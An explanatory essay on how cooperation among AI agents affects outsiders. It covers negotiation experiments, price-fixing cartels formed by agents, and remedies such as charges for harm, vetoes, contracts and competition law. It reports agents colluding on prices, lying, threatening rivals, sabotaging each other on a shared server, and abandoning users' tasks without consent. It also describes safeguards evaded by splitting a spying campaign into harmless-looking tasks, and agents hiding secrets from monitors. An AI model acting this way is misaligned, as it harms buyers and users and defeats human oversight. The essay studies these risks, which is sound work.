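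## What happens to outsiders when AI agents cooperate?

The results so far mostly assume that the members of a subgroup get as much as they can from their own agreement. AI agents may fail to do this, and their deal would then be inefficient even for the subgroup, regardless of its effect on outsiders. In recent experiments, the best models came close to efficient deals in simple negotiations but fell short in more complicated ones.

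### How good are the deals for the parties themselves?

When two agents haggle over the price of a single item, any price between the seller's cost and the most the buyer would pay is efficient. The outcome can therefore be inefficient only if they miss a worthwhile sale or make one that isn't worthwhile. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over electronics, vehicles and real estate. The buyers' budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, where no price is acceptable to both sides. Some buyer agents exceeded their budgets, some sellers accepted less than cost, and some pairs negotiated at length without reaching a deal.

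Supply contracts leave more room for error, because the quantity determines how much profit there is to divide. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The prompts gave the payoff formulas but no advice on what to offer. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and earned 95.4% of the highest possible joint profit.

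The strongest of the nine models realized 98.9% of the possible profit and the weakest 91.0%. In 19.2% of their negotiations, the weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one party, while the strongest never did. Such a contract is not a Pareto improvement over no deal.

These profit figures leave out the cost of delay. The agents took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for fully rational bargainers. Liang and Xu estimate that delay wastes 21% to 34% of the possible profit, but they present this as a stress test. Three rounds between software agents might take only seconds, so the real loss could be much smaller unless a person has to approve each offer.

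Contracts with many terms are harder. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery time, color and warranty. Each agent had private weights for the terms, so both could gain if each conceded terms that mattered less to it. In some trials, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

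The agents understood these lists but used them poorly. When only the seller had a list, the buyer's payoff rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044, on a scale where 0 is no deal and 1 is a party's ideal contract. Sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to name a concession and a demand before each offer. Among informed agents, the requirement did not make contracts more efficient, and the share of failed talks rose from 13% to 20%.

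When both sides had lists, their contracts were closer to efficient ones, with an average distance of 0.053 instead of 0.084. But these averages exclude failed talks. If failed talks count as zero, the lists raised the two parties' average total from 0.95 to 0.99 in one experiment and lowered it from 1.05 to 1.01 in the other, so it is unclear whether the lists helped overall. These experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones may be better at trading concessions.

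### A market with few effects on outsiders

In Anthropic's Project Deal, AI agents bought and sold goods for 69 employees. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then negotiated on their own over more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Each sale hardly affected anyone outside it. When one employee bought another's snowboard, for example, the rest lost only the chance to buy it. The agents could also all use money and trade with one another, two of the conditions that help pairwise trade become efficient for everyone.

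The number of deals doesn't show how many good trades the agents missed or whether every trade was worthwhile. For example, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, compared with a median price of $12. These price differences only move money between buyer and seller. But people with the stronger model also completed about two more deals each, so those with the weaker model may have missed some gains from trade.

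### Sellers who agree on prices

A deal can also benefit its parties at other people's expense. In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which three to eight agents competed on price. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximize its own profit. In the simplest market of this kind, buyers go to the cheapest seller, and competition pushes the price down toward 10. But when the agents had a private channel, they colluded. One complained in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

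When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers with equal costs also charge equal prices when they compete hard. If the price stays well above 10, buyers lose as much as they would under an explicit agreement, and a regulator would find no agreement to prosecute.

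Anthropic gives no figure for buyers' losses, but a made-up example shows how they arise. Suppose buyers buy 30 − *p* units in total at a price of *p*, and each unit costs the sellers 10. The buyers' gain is what the units are worth to them minus what they pay.

| Price | Units sold | Sellers' joint profit | Buyers' gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, under competition | 20 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
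| 12, with a low price floor | 18 | 36 | 162 | 198 |
| 20, the best price for the sellers | 10 | 100 | 50 | 150 |

A price of 20 is efficient for the sellers because no other price would earn them more in total. It is inefficient for buyers and sellers together because someone who would pay 15 for a unit goes without, although selling that person one at 15 would benefit both parties and hurt nobody. The sellers forgo such sales because they cannot cut the price for one buyer without cutting it for everyone.

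Most of what the buyers lose goes to the sellers. A price floor of 12 costs buyers 38 and earns the sellers 36, so total surplus falls by only 2. This loss grows with the square of the markup, just as the loss in the shared computing system grew with the square of the harm, and it reaches 50 when the price is 20. If buyers purchased the same amount at any price, a cartel would only move money from buyers to sellers, and the outcome would be efficient even if it were unfair.

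### Cartels that form and break

Each member of a cartel has a reason to cheat. If three sellers split the profit of 100 equally, one that charges slightly less than 20 can take all the customers and earn almost 100 instead of 33. AI agents have formed and broken price agreements in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs in which models run competing vending-machine businesses.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes an Arena contest between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 initiated price collusion. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Because the Arena contest involved different models, similarity between copies of one model alone cannot explain the collusion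 there.

According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, a later model, Claude Opus 5, proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices and then broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. At one point, Opus 5 recognized that fixing prices could violate US antitrust law, but it later proposed similar schemes.

When sellers break a price agreement, the price falls and buyers benefit. Distrust among sellers can therefore make the market more efficient overall, even though it leaves the sellers worse off. As in the earlier example of a polluting monopolist, one problem limits the damage from another.

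A forum post, *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, describes cartels in eight-round auctions. All the models tested used a messaging channel to agree on and enforce price floors, although their prompts did not suggest this.

In Anthropic's pricing experiment and in Vending-Bench Arena, the agents' goal was to make money and did not include buyers' interests. Training also affects how agents pursue such a goal. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that Claude began forming illegal cartels in the Arena after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents. It also lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behavior partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks. Anderson writes that it disappeared when Anthropic left both out of the training for Opus 4.8. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*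 (2026) found that this model still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models did.

### Collusion, and the people the agents work for

In their 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues use "collusion" to mean undesirable cooperation between AI agents. They distinguish it from miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together, and from conflict, where agents fail to cooperate because their goals differ. Whether cooperation counts as collusion depends on its effects on outsiders. A price cartel is undesirable because it harms buyers, but most people would welcome an agreement between the same agents on how to share a network's bandwidth.

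These outsiders can include the people the agents work for. Anthropic asked three agents to rewrite the same program on one server, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them. They shut down rival processes, locked one another out and spread malicious software. Some models mostly fought until one agent won by force or time ran out, but Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs.

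In several of these runs, the agents held a contest to see whose version performed best, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had assigned. This may well have been better for everyone than an endless fight that left the server unusable, but the agents did not ask the losing users. In one case, an agent also looked for performance measures that seemed neutral but would probably favor its own language. A truce can thus be efficient for the agents' purposes without being the best available deal for their users.

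Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that a group of agents may lack a safety property that each member has, such as willingness to accept human correction, or may have a dangerous ability that no member has alone. In one case, hackers divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Safeguards that judged each task by itself missed the harm. Similarly, checking that each subgroup's agreement is efficient for its members does not show how the agreements affect one another.

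Efficiency carries over from subgroups to the whole group under well-defined conditions. The safety argument rests mainly on a few incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These cases show that the problem is real but not how common it is.

### How agents treat their own group

Agents may also favor members of their own group when no agreement requires it. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) divided agents, usually eight at a time, into groups with arbitrary names. For ten rounds, each agent split ten points between a member of its own group and a member of another. Each agent then made several separate decisions in which it could also keep points for itself.

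In these later decisions, the group names alone led agents to give their own side about 2 points more than the other. A history of earlier rounds added another 3.5 to 8 points to that gap for 11 of the 15 OpenAI models tested. The agents were largely copying what they had seen. The favoritism nearly vanished when Chen gave them an invented history in which everyone shared equally, and agents favored the other group when the history showed their own group doing so.

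OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra split points evenly in live play, but it favored its own group by 5.6 points after seeing a history in which each group favored itself. On some smaller models, a more plainly worded prompt almost completely removed the effect of history.

Outsiders can lose points in this experiment, but total surplus cannot fall, because every decision divides exactly ten points. Whatever an outsider doesn't get goes to someone else, so every division is efficient. Favoritism would reduce the total if the experiment made each point given to the other group worth 2 to its recipient and every other point worth 1. An agent that gave 8 points to its own side and 2 to the other would then create a value of 12, when it could have created 20 by giving all ten to the outsider. This change would test whether agents pass up better deals because the best partner belongs to another group.

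Chen also offered agents a free move to another group, in societies where some groups were richer than others. With eight of the 15 models, no agent accepted. This reluctance to leave might make agents slow to replace their local agreements with a wider one, although moving to another group is different from merging two groups.

### How agents choose their groups

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), six agents based on 2024 models formed teams to answer questions across 2,400 episodes. Agents could switch teams one at a time, and a division into teams counted as stable if no agent said it would prefer another team or being on its own.

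The agents reached a stable division in 41.8% of episodes with an ordinary prompt and in 73.2% with a prompt that had them compare the teams' skills, likely performance and coordination costs. The share of correct answers also rose, from 72% to 81%.

In Guo and colleagues' experiment, each agent's payoff depends only on its own team, so the design excludes effects on outsiders. A team's value is calculated from the best score any member has in each skill, minus a coordination penalty that grows with the size of the team, and is divided equally among the members. By the published formula and skill scores, every agent would get at least 0.51 by working alone and at most 0.20 in any team, so working alone would have been best for each agent and would have maximized total surplus. Stability is a poor guide to efficiency here, because any teams of two or more that counted as stable were stable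 only according to the agents' stated preferences.

### The missing experiment

Some experiments do measure the outcome for everyone. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language models write strategies for groups of up to 256 players. In one of their three games, each player either keeps one unit or puts it into a common fund, which doubles the money and divides it equally among all players. When they simulated users who copied whichever approaches earned more, selfish strategies came to dominate in larger groups, and total payoffs were low.

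The players in these games are anonymous and cannot communicate, so subgroups cannot make agreements. In a group of 64, each contribution returns only 2/64 of its value to each player, so a subgroup whose members could all agree to contribute would gain only if it had more than 32 members.

No experiment described in this section tests how efficient the result is for everyone after subgroups of AI agents have made agreements. The earlier chip-trading game studied by Zhu, Thain and colleagues comes closer, but its players are people with help from a model.

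Researchers could use the shared computing system for the missing test. Four agents would each represent a different firm and know the exact payoff formula, so mistaken beliefs about payoffs could not explain a loss. Software would enforce their agreements, as it does in some of Wyse and colleagues' experiments. Researchers would compare three versions. In the first, agents could sign agreements only in pairs. In the second, all four would negotiate together from the start. In the third, they would sign in pairs and then meet as a group, and the pair agreements would remain in force if the group talks failed.

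The researchers would also vary *c*, the harm per unit. This table gives the total surplus that theory predicts when the agents in an agreement jointly choose the levels that are best for them as a group.

| Effect of each unit on every other agent | No agreements | Two separate pairs agree | All four agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of 2 (*c* = 2) | 0 | 20 | 36 |
| None (*c* = 0) | 144 | 144 | 144 |
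| Benefit of 2 (*c* = −2) | 288 | 308 | 324 |

The case without externalities is a control. If agents fell short of 144 there, they would be having trouble with the task itself. In the other cases, the researchers would first check whether each pair was locally efficient. If both pairs were locally efficient but total surplus was 20 instead of 36, the cause would be the externality, not poor bargaining within the pairs.

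The agents should also be free to refuse a partner, which would show whether they free ride or settle for the full agreement. Recording each agent's payoff as well as the total would show who bears any loss.

Including models from several developers would be useful, because copies of the same model often make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's software projects, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. Copies might therefore coordinate unusually well, or all try to stay out of an agreement at once.

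Pair agreements raise the total in this system whenever *c* is not zero, so a second game should cover cases where they reduce it. The earlier dataset game would work well, because each swap benefits both partners but all three agents are worse off once every pair has swapped. Researchers could let the agents negotiate only in pairs in some trials and let all three discuss a binding ban on swaps in others. If the agents swapped in the first kind of trial but accepted the ban in the second, the order and scope of the talks would explain the loss.

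## Which rules make local deals safe for the whole group?

A ban on swaps would prevent those that lead the dataset owners to an outcome they all dislike, but it would also block swaps that do more good than harm. Other rules allow local deals but either limit the harm to outsiders or make the parties pay for it. All these rules require someone to know certain facts, and most require someone with power over every agent involved.

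### Charging for harm

In the two-group computing system, each unit of one group's activity lowers the other group's payoff by 8. If the operator charged each group 8 per unit of its own activity, both would choose the efficient level of 2 instead of 6. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed such charges in the early twentieth century.

The groups benefit only if the operator returns the charges to them. At level 2, each group makes 20, loses 16 to the other's activity and pays a charge of 16. It ends up with −12, the same as before, while the operator collects 32. If the operator split the charges equally, each group would get back half of whatever it paid, so the effective charge would be 4 per unit and both would choose level 4. Giving each group what the other paid works better, because both then stay at level 2 and end up with 4 each.

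Paying the victims also prevents double counting when groups make agreements. Suppose four groups share the system with *c* = 2, so that each unit does a total of 6 in harm to the other three groups. A group acting alone and charged 6 per unit chooses 3, the efficient level. But if A and B sign a pair agreement and the victims aren't paid, A and B count the harm they do each other twice, once through the agreement and once through the charge, so they cut back to 2, which is too low. The operator could lower their charge to 4, but would then have to keep track of every agreement.

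If each victim receives its share of the charge, B gets 2 of the 6 that A pays, which removes the double counting from the pair's joint accounts. Every group then runs at 3 and gets 9, regardless of which groups have agreements with one another. With full compensation, no subgroup affects outsiders' payoffs, so agreements that are efficient within a subgroup stay efficient for the whole group, as they do without externalities.

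However, a fully compensated victim has no reason to avoid harm. Even if D could avoid a loss of 18 by moving its jobs to another server for 1, it would not move them. Agents might even join the system just to collect compensation.

An operator can also cap activity. In a study for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend prices, quotas or rationing for resources that agents of different organizations share. They argue that voluntary restraint fails because an organization that holds its agents back loses out to those that don't. In the two-group example, a cap of 2 would work as well as the charge, but it adapts less easily to change. If the value of A's activity rose from 12*a* to 16*a*, A's efficient level would be 4. A charge of 8 would lead A to choose that level, while the cap would keep it at 2. But a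 cap is safer when slightly too much activity would crash the system.

### Measuring harm when groups can lie

The operator of a computing system can measure how much one group's jobs delay another's, but other harms, such as lost sales, may be known only to the victim. Suppose only A harms B, by 8 per unit, and the operator charges A whatever harm per unit B reports and keeps the money. If B overstates the harm as 12, A shuts down. B avoids 16 in harm, but A loses activity worth 20, so total surplus falls by 4.

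B would tell the truth if it had to pay an amount equal to A's loss from its report. A report of *r* makes A cut its level by *r*/2, so A loses *r*²/4 and B gains 4*r*. B's net gain after the payment, 4*r* − *r*²/4, is largest at *r* = 8, the true harm. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism applies this idea by making each participant pay for the effect of its own report on everyone else.

If the operator doesn't know A's payoffs either, the mechanism requires both groups to report their payoffs and pay 16 each, so the operator collects 32 of the total surplus of 40. Returning the money in a way that depends on the reports would give the groups a new reason to lie.

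Victims can also agree on what to report. Suppose A's activity harms B and C by 4 each per unit, but both report 12. A shuts down, and neither victim pays anything because either report alone would have stopped A. This local agreement helps B and C but lowers total surplus by 4.

Scheid and colleagues avoid reports by having the victim, B, find the right payment through trial and error. B offers A a fixed payment for a particular action over many rounds and counts how often A takes it. If A usually takes it, B lowers the offer. Otherwise, B raises it. After finding the lowest payment that works for each action, B adds a small margin and experiments to learn which action is worth paying for.

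The total loss from these experiments grows more slowly than the number of rounds. When A uses a standard learning algorithm, the loss grows roughly as the number of rounds to the power of 3/4, so 16 times as many rounds produce roughly eight times the loss, and the average loss per round halves. Scheid and colleagues simulated two firms with ten possible actions over five million rounds. The upstream firm settled on the action that was best for itself when there were no payments, but payments led it to settle on the one that was best for both firms together.

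Software agents might get through that many rounds quickly, but the payoffs would have to stay the same throughout. The proof also assumes that A learns to choose whichever option currently has the highest payoff. If A planned ahead, it could refuse low offers during the search to make B overestimate the price. The method covers only two players, only one of whom can harm the other, and Scheid and colleagues leave the case of many agents open.

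### Leaving outsiders exactly as they were

In 1976, the economists Murray Kemp and Henry Wan proved that any group of countries can form a customs union that makes no one worse off, inside or outside the union. The union removes all trade barriers between its members and keeps their combined trade with the rest of the world unchanged for each good.

Suppose countries A and B together import eight tons of steel from outsiders at a price of 9. A has a tariff of 1 and B has a tariff of 5, so the last ton is worth 10 to buyers in A and 14 to buyers in B. If one ton goes to B instead of A, the two countries together gain about 4, and the outsiders still sell eight tons at 9. The two countries can keep shifting steel until the last ton is worth the same in both, say 12. A common tariff of 3 then keeps their total imports at eight tons. If someone in A loses, the winners can compensate them and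 still come out ahead.

Kemp and Wan concluded that unions could keep admitting members on these terms until the whole world traded freely. They suggested that one reason this doesn't happen is that countries have trouble choosing partners and dividing the gains. World trade rules also demand less than the theorem, requiring only that a union's tariffs on outsiders be no higher overall than before. Outsiders can therefore still lose sales when members start buying from one another.

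The theorem is about countries, but extrapolating from it suggests that, to be safe for the whole group, a deal between AI agents would have to hold fixed everything that passes between its parties and outsiders. This includes the total load on a shared system, the quantities the parties buy and sell, and the prices they offer. Suppose A and B each have a quota of four hours on a shared computer, where *a* hours are worth 16*a* − *a*² to A and *b* hours are worth 8*b* − *b*² to B. If B sells A two hours, their joint payoff rises from 64 to 72, and outsiders still face a load of eight hours. Under the same rule, competing sellers could share a warehouse but could not agree to cut their sales from 20 units to 10.

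This limit leaves any existing harm in place. If four groups all run at level 6, the limit stops a pair from going higher, but it gives nobody a reason to cut back to 3. The baseline can also become outdated. If the sellers' costs fell from 10 to 8, competition would push the price down to 8, but a cartel that kept charging 10 would still comply.

Sometimes there is nothing useful to hold fixed. When A and B swap datasets, C loses simply because its rivals have more data, so the limit would forbid every swap.

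### Consent of those affected

Outsiders could instead receive a veto over deals that harm them. Yang and Kandasamy give an example in which A owns dataset 1, B owns dataset 2 and C owns both. If A and B swap, C's rivals each gain a dataset, and C cannot gain anything in return because it already has both. C would therefore veto the swap.

If each pair competes at *β* = 0.2, the veto deprives A and B of 0.8 each and spares C a loss of 0.4, so it lowers the total. At *β* = 0.6, it deprives them of 0.4 each and spares C a loss of 1.2, so it raises the total. C would use its veto in both cases. Every pair in the model competes to some extent, so every swap harms every outsider, and outsiders who could veto single swaps would block all exchange among three or more agents.

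Consent works better for packages of deals than for single deals. Suppose A, B and C each own one dataset and *β* is 0.2. C would veto a swap between A and B because it would lower C's payoff from 0.6 to 0.2. But if all three pairs swap, everyone's payoff rises to 1.8, so all three would approve the package. Payments would help too, since A and B could easily compensate C for its loss of 0.4. But if there were many outsiders, each could hold out for most of the gain.

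Yang and Kandasamy reject the veto partly because A and B could swap in private. In their own protocol, CLEAR, a planner, such as the administrator of a data-sharing consortium, proposes swaps that agents can accept or refuse. CLEAR has to keep agents from refusing a swap because they would rather wait for one with a weaker competitor, or because they hope to get a rare dataset from the same partner instead of a common one.

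CLEAR removes the first reason by starting with the pairs that compete least and scheduling as many swaps between them as possible. To remove the second, it goes back over the swaps already scheduled and checks whether a different choice of datasets would have made more swaps possible. Yang and Kandasamy prove three results:

- An agent does at least as well by joining as by staying out while the others trade.
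- If everyone else accepts all proposals, accepting them is also best for the remaining agent.
- When the protocol ends, no two agents can both gain from another swap, unless they have already refused it.

These guarantees do not include efficiency. In the earlier example with *β* = 0.6, all three agents still end up worse off than they started, although an agent that stayed out would do even worse. Yang and Kandasamy conjecture that CLEAR is efficient when competition is weak, and they prove it under the further assumption that at least one agent ends up with every dataset. Their simulations support that assumption.

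The planner must also know what each agent owns and how strongly each pair competes. Yang and Kandasamy prove that a protocol that continues until no beneficial swaps remain cannot always get agents to report their holdings honestly. An agent with many datasets can hide some, so that the planner schedules it to receive data it already has. This can use up a swap that would have helped a competitor.

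### Contracts and mediators

Agents can also write their own rules. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models from 2024 and 2025 in four games where each player is tempted to act selfishly: the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public-goods game. In the public-goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it to a fund that grows by half and is split equally among all three. Each player gets 1.5 units if all contribute, but a player who keeps its unit while the other two contribute gets 2.

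A contract can remove the temptation by having players agree, in effect, to a charge for harm. If a player who keeps its unit must pay the others a total of 0.6, its payoff falls from 2 to 1.4, and it does better by contributing. A mediator instead chooses actions for players who delegate to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, it might announce that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, but act selfishly for a player who delegates alone.

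Each agent proposed a contract or mediator, and the agents then voted on which to use. This table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone acts selfishly and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column gives the payoffs after users have gradually switched to the models that earn the most.

| Device | Average payoff | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
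| Reputation, with a new partner each round | 0.23–0.32 | – |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts raised the total but left it unevenly divided. A version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14, more than it would have received under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Some contracts were also hard for the models to write. In the public-goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made contributing the best choice whatever the others did, but in the trust game most models wrote such contracts only 50% to 67% of the time.

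Wyse and colleagues compared contracts written in code with contracts written in ordinary language. Each of six models played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. Without contracts, agents broke 32% of their promises to supply chips, and pairs earned 77% of the highest possible joint score. With coded contracts for chips, pairs earned 89% of it.

On boards where each agent needed the other's chips, both agents reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a coded contract and 46% with one in ordinary language. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of moves, usually slightly too few, so the agents still had to trade. Agents with an ordinary-language contract proposed and accepted fewer trades, often because they thought the contract already gave them what they needed.

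Neither study includes outsiders. In CoopEval, every player that a contract affects votes on it, and Wyse and colleagues' game has only two players. The results therefore show that contracts help the parties, but such contracts can harm everyone else, as when sellers agree on prices. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could support collusion.

### Forbidding some agreements

Competition law deals with this problem by prohibiting agreements such as price-fixing. *AI and collusion* (2026), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces that law, describes four ways in which pricing software can support collusion. Rivals may agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement, as two online poster sellers did in a 2016 case. Rivals may also share sensitive information through a common software supplier. Their programs may react so predictably to one another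 that competition weakens. Or AI systems told to maximize profit may learn to coordinate without being instructed to.

The first is clearly illegal, and the second can be. On 2 March 2026, the CMA announced an investigation into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared sensitive information through a pricing tool run by CoStar, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*. The third and fourth are harder to prosecute. UK law prohibits an "agreement or concerted practice" between businesses, which roughly means knowingly cooperating instead of competing. Linklaters' *Agentic AI* notes that businesses that merely behave alike are not breaking the law.

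The agents in Anthropic's pricing experiment would probably fall on both sides of this distinction, since some agreed on price floors and others only matched one another's public prices.

EU law takes a similar approach. MLex reports that EU official Linsey McCallum told a conference that enforcers need not prove an agreement if they can show a concerted practice or an exchange of sensitive information. She also said a large-scale check of pricing algorithms had found possible warning signs. In the Eturas case, described in Mondaq's *Europe steps up antitrust enforcement against algorithmic pricing*, the EU's top court held that travel agencies could be liable for accepting a booking system's automatic cap on discounts, even though they had no formal agreement with one another. Agencies that knew of the cap were expected to object publicly or report it. By the same reasoning, a firm that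 learns its agent has joined a cartel and lets it continue would have a weak defence.

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. That guidance concerns consumer law, but the CMA's advice on collusion likewise tells firms to understand their pricing systems, stress-test the prompts and consider explicit instructions not to collude. The OECD suggests that liability may have to depend less on intent and more on how a firm designs and oversees its agents.

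After a market investigation, the CMA can impose remedies for coordination even if it cannot prove that the businesses had an agreement or any common understanding. This comes closer to judging a deal by its effect on outsiders, but it requires a detailed study of each market.

Penalties may also be too low to deter a profitable cartel. UK fines can reach 10% of a business's annual turnover. In the earlier example, the sellers take in 200 at the cartel price of 20 and make a profit of 100. If that 200 were their entire turnover for the year, their fines could total at most 20. Individuals also risk disqualification as directors and, in some cases, criminal conviction, but these penalties would not deter an AI agent.

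Few cases have tested these rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development issued report on algorithmic pricing* reports that authorities in the G7 countries have similar concerns but have taken only limited enforcement action.

According to Reid and colleagues, the operator of a shared marketplace has to make safeguards a condition of entry when the agents in it have different owners. Firms usually benefit when their agents collude, so they have little reason to prevent it. Under these safeguards, firms would log their agents' messages and reasoning, and the operator would watch for prices that move together and suspend the agents involved. Reid and colleagues warn against training agents not to trigger this monitoring, because the agents may learn to coordinate in less visible ways. The CMA cites an experiment in which agents told not to share secrets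 learned to hide them in a message about the weather.

A ban can also block useful agreements. When the four computing groups agree to cut their activity from 6 to 3, they restrict output, as a cartel does, but their cuts help the other users of the system instead of hurting customers. EU and UK law exempt some restrictive agreements if they bring enough benefit and consumers get a fair share of it, so somebody still has to assess the effect on outsiders.

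### The rules compared

| Rule | Information needed | Enforcement | Inefficiency that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for harm, paid to victims | Harm per unit to each victim | System operator or government | Wrong charges when victims exaggerate; victims who don't protect themselves |
| Hold effects on outsiders fixed | What the parties exchanged with outsiders before the deal | System operator or trade authority | All the harm that existed before |
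| Veto for harmed outsiders | Who would lose from each deal | Whoever must approve deals | Good deals blocked, unless agents vote on packages or can pay |
| CLEAR | Each agent's data and rivals | Consortium administrator | Everyone may end up worse off than at the start |
| Contracts and mediators | What the parties do | Software or courts | Harm to anyone who has not signed |
| Ban on some agreements | Which agreements exist and whom they hurt | Competition authority or marketplace | Coordination without an agreement; useful deals lost |

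Most of these rules depend on someone controlling the place where the agents meet. For example, a cloud provider can charge for load, and a marketplace can suspend sellers. Reid and colleagues also describe open environments, where agents meet over the public internet and no one is in charge. Contracts may still work there if software enforces them, but of these rules, contracts do the least for outsiders. Competition authorities can still fine the firms behind a cartel if they can work out whose agents took part.
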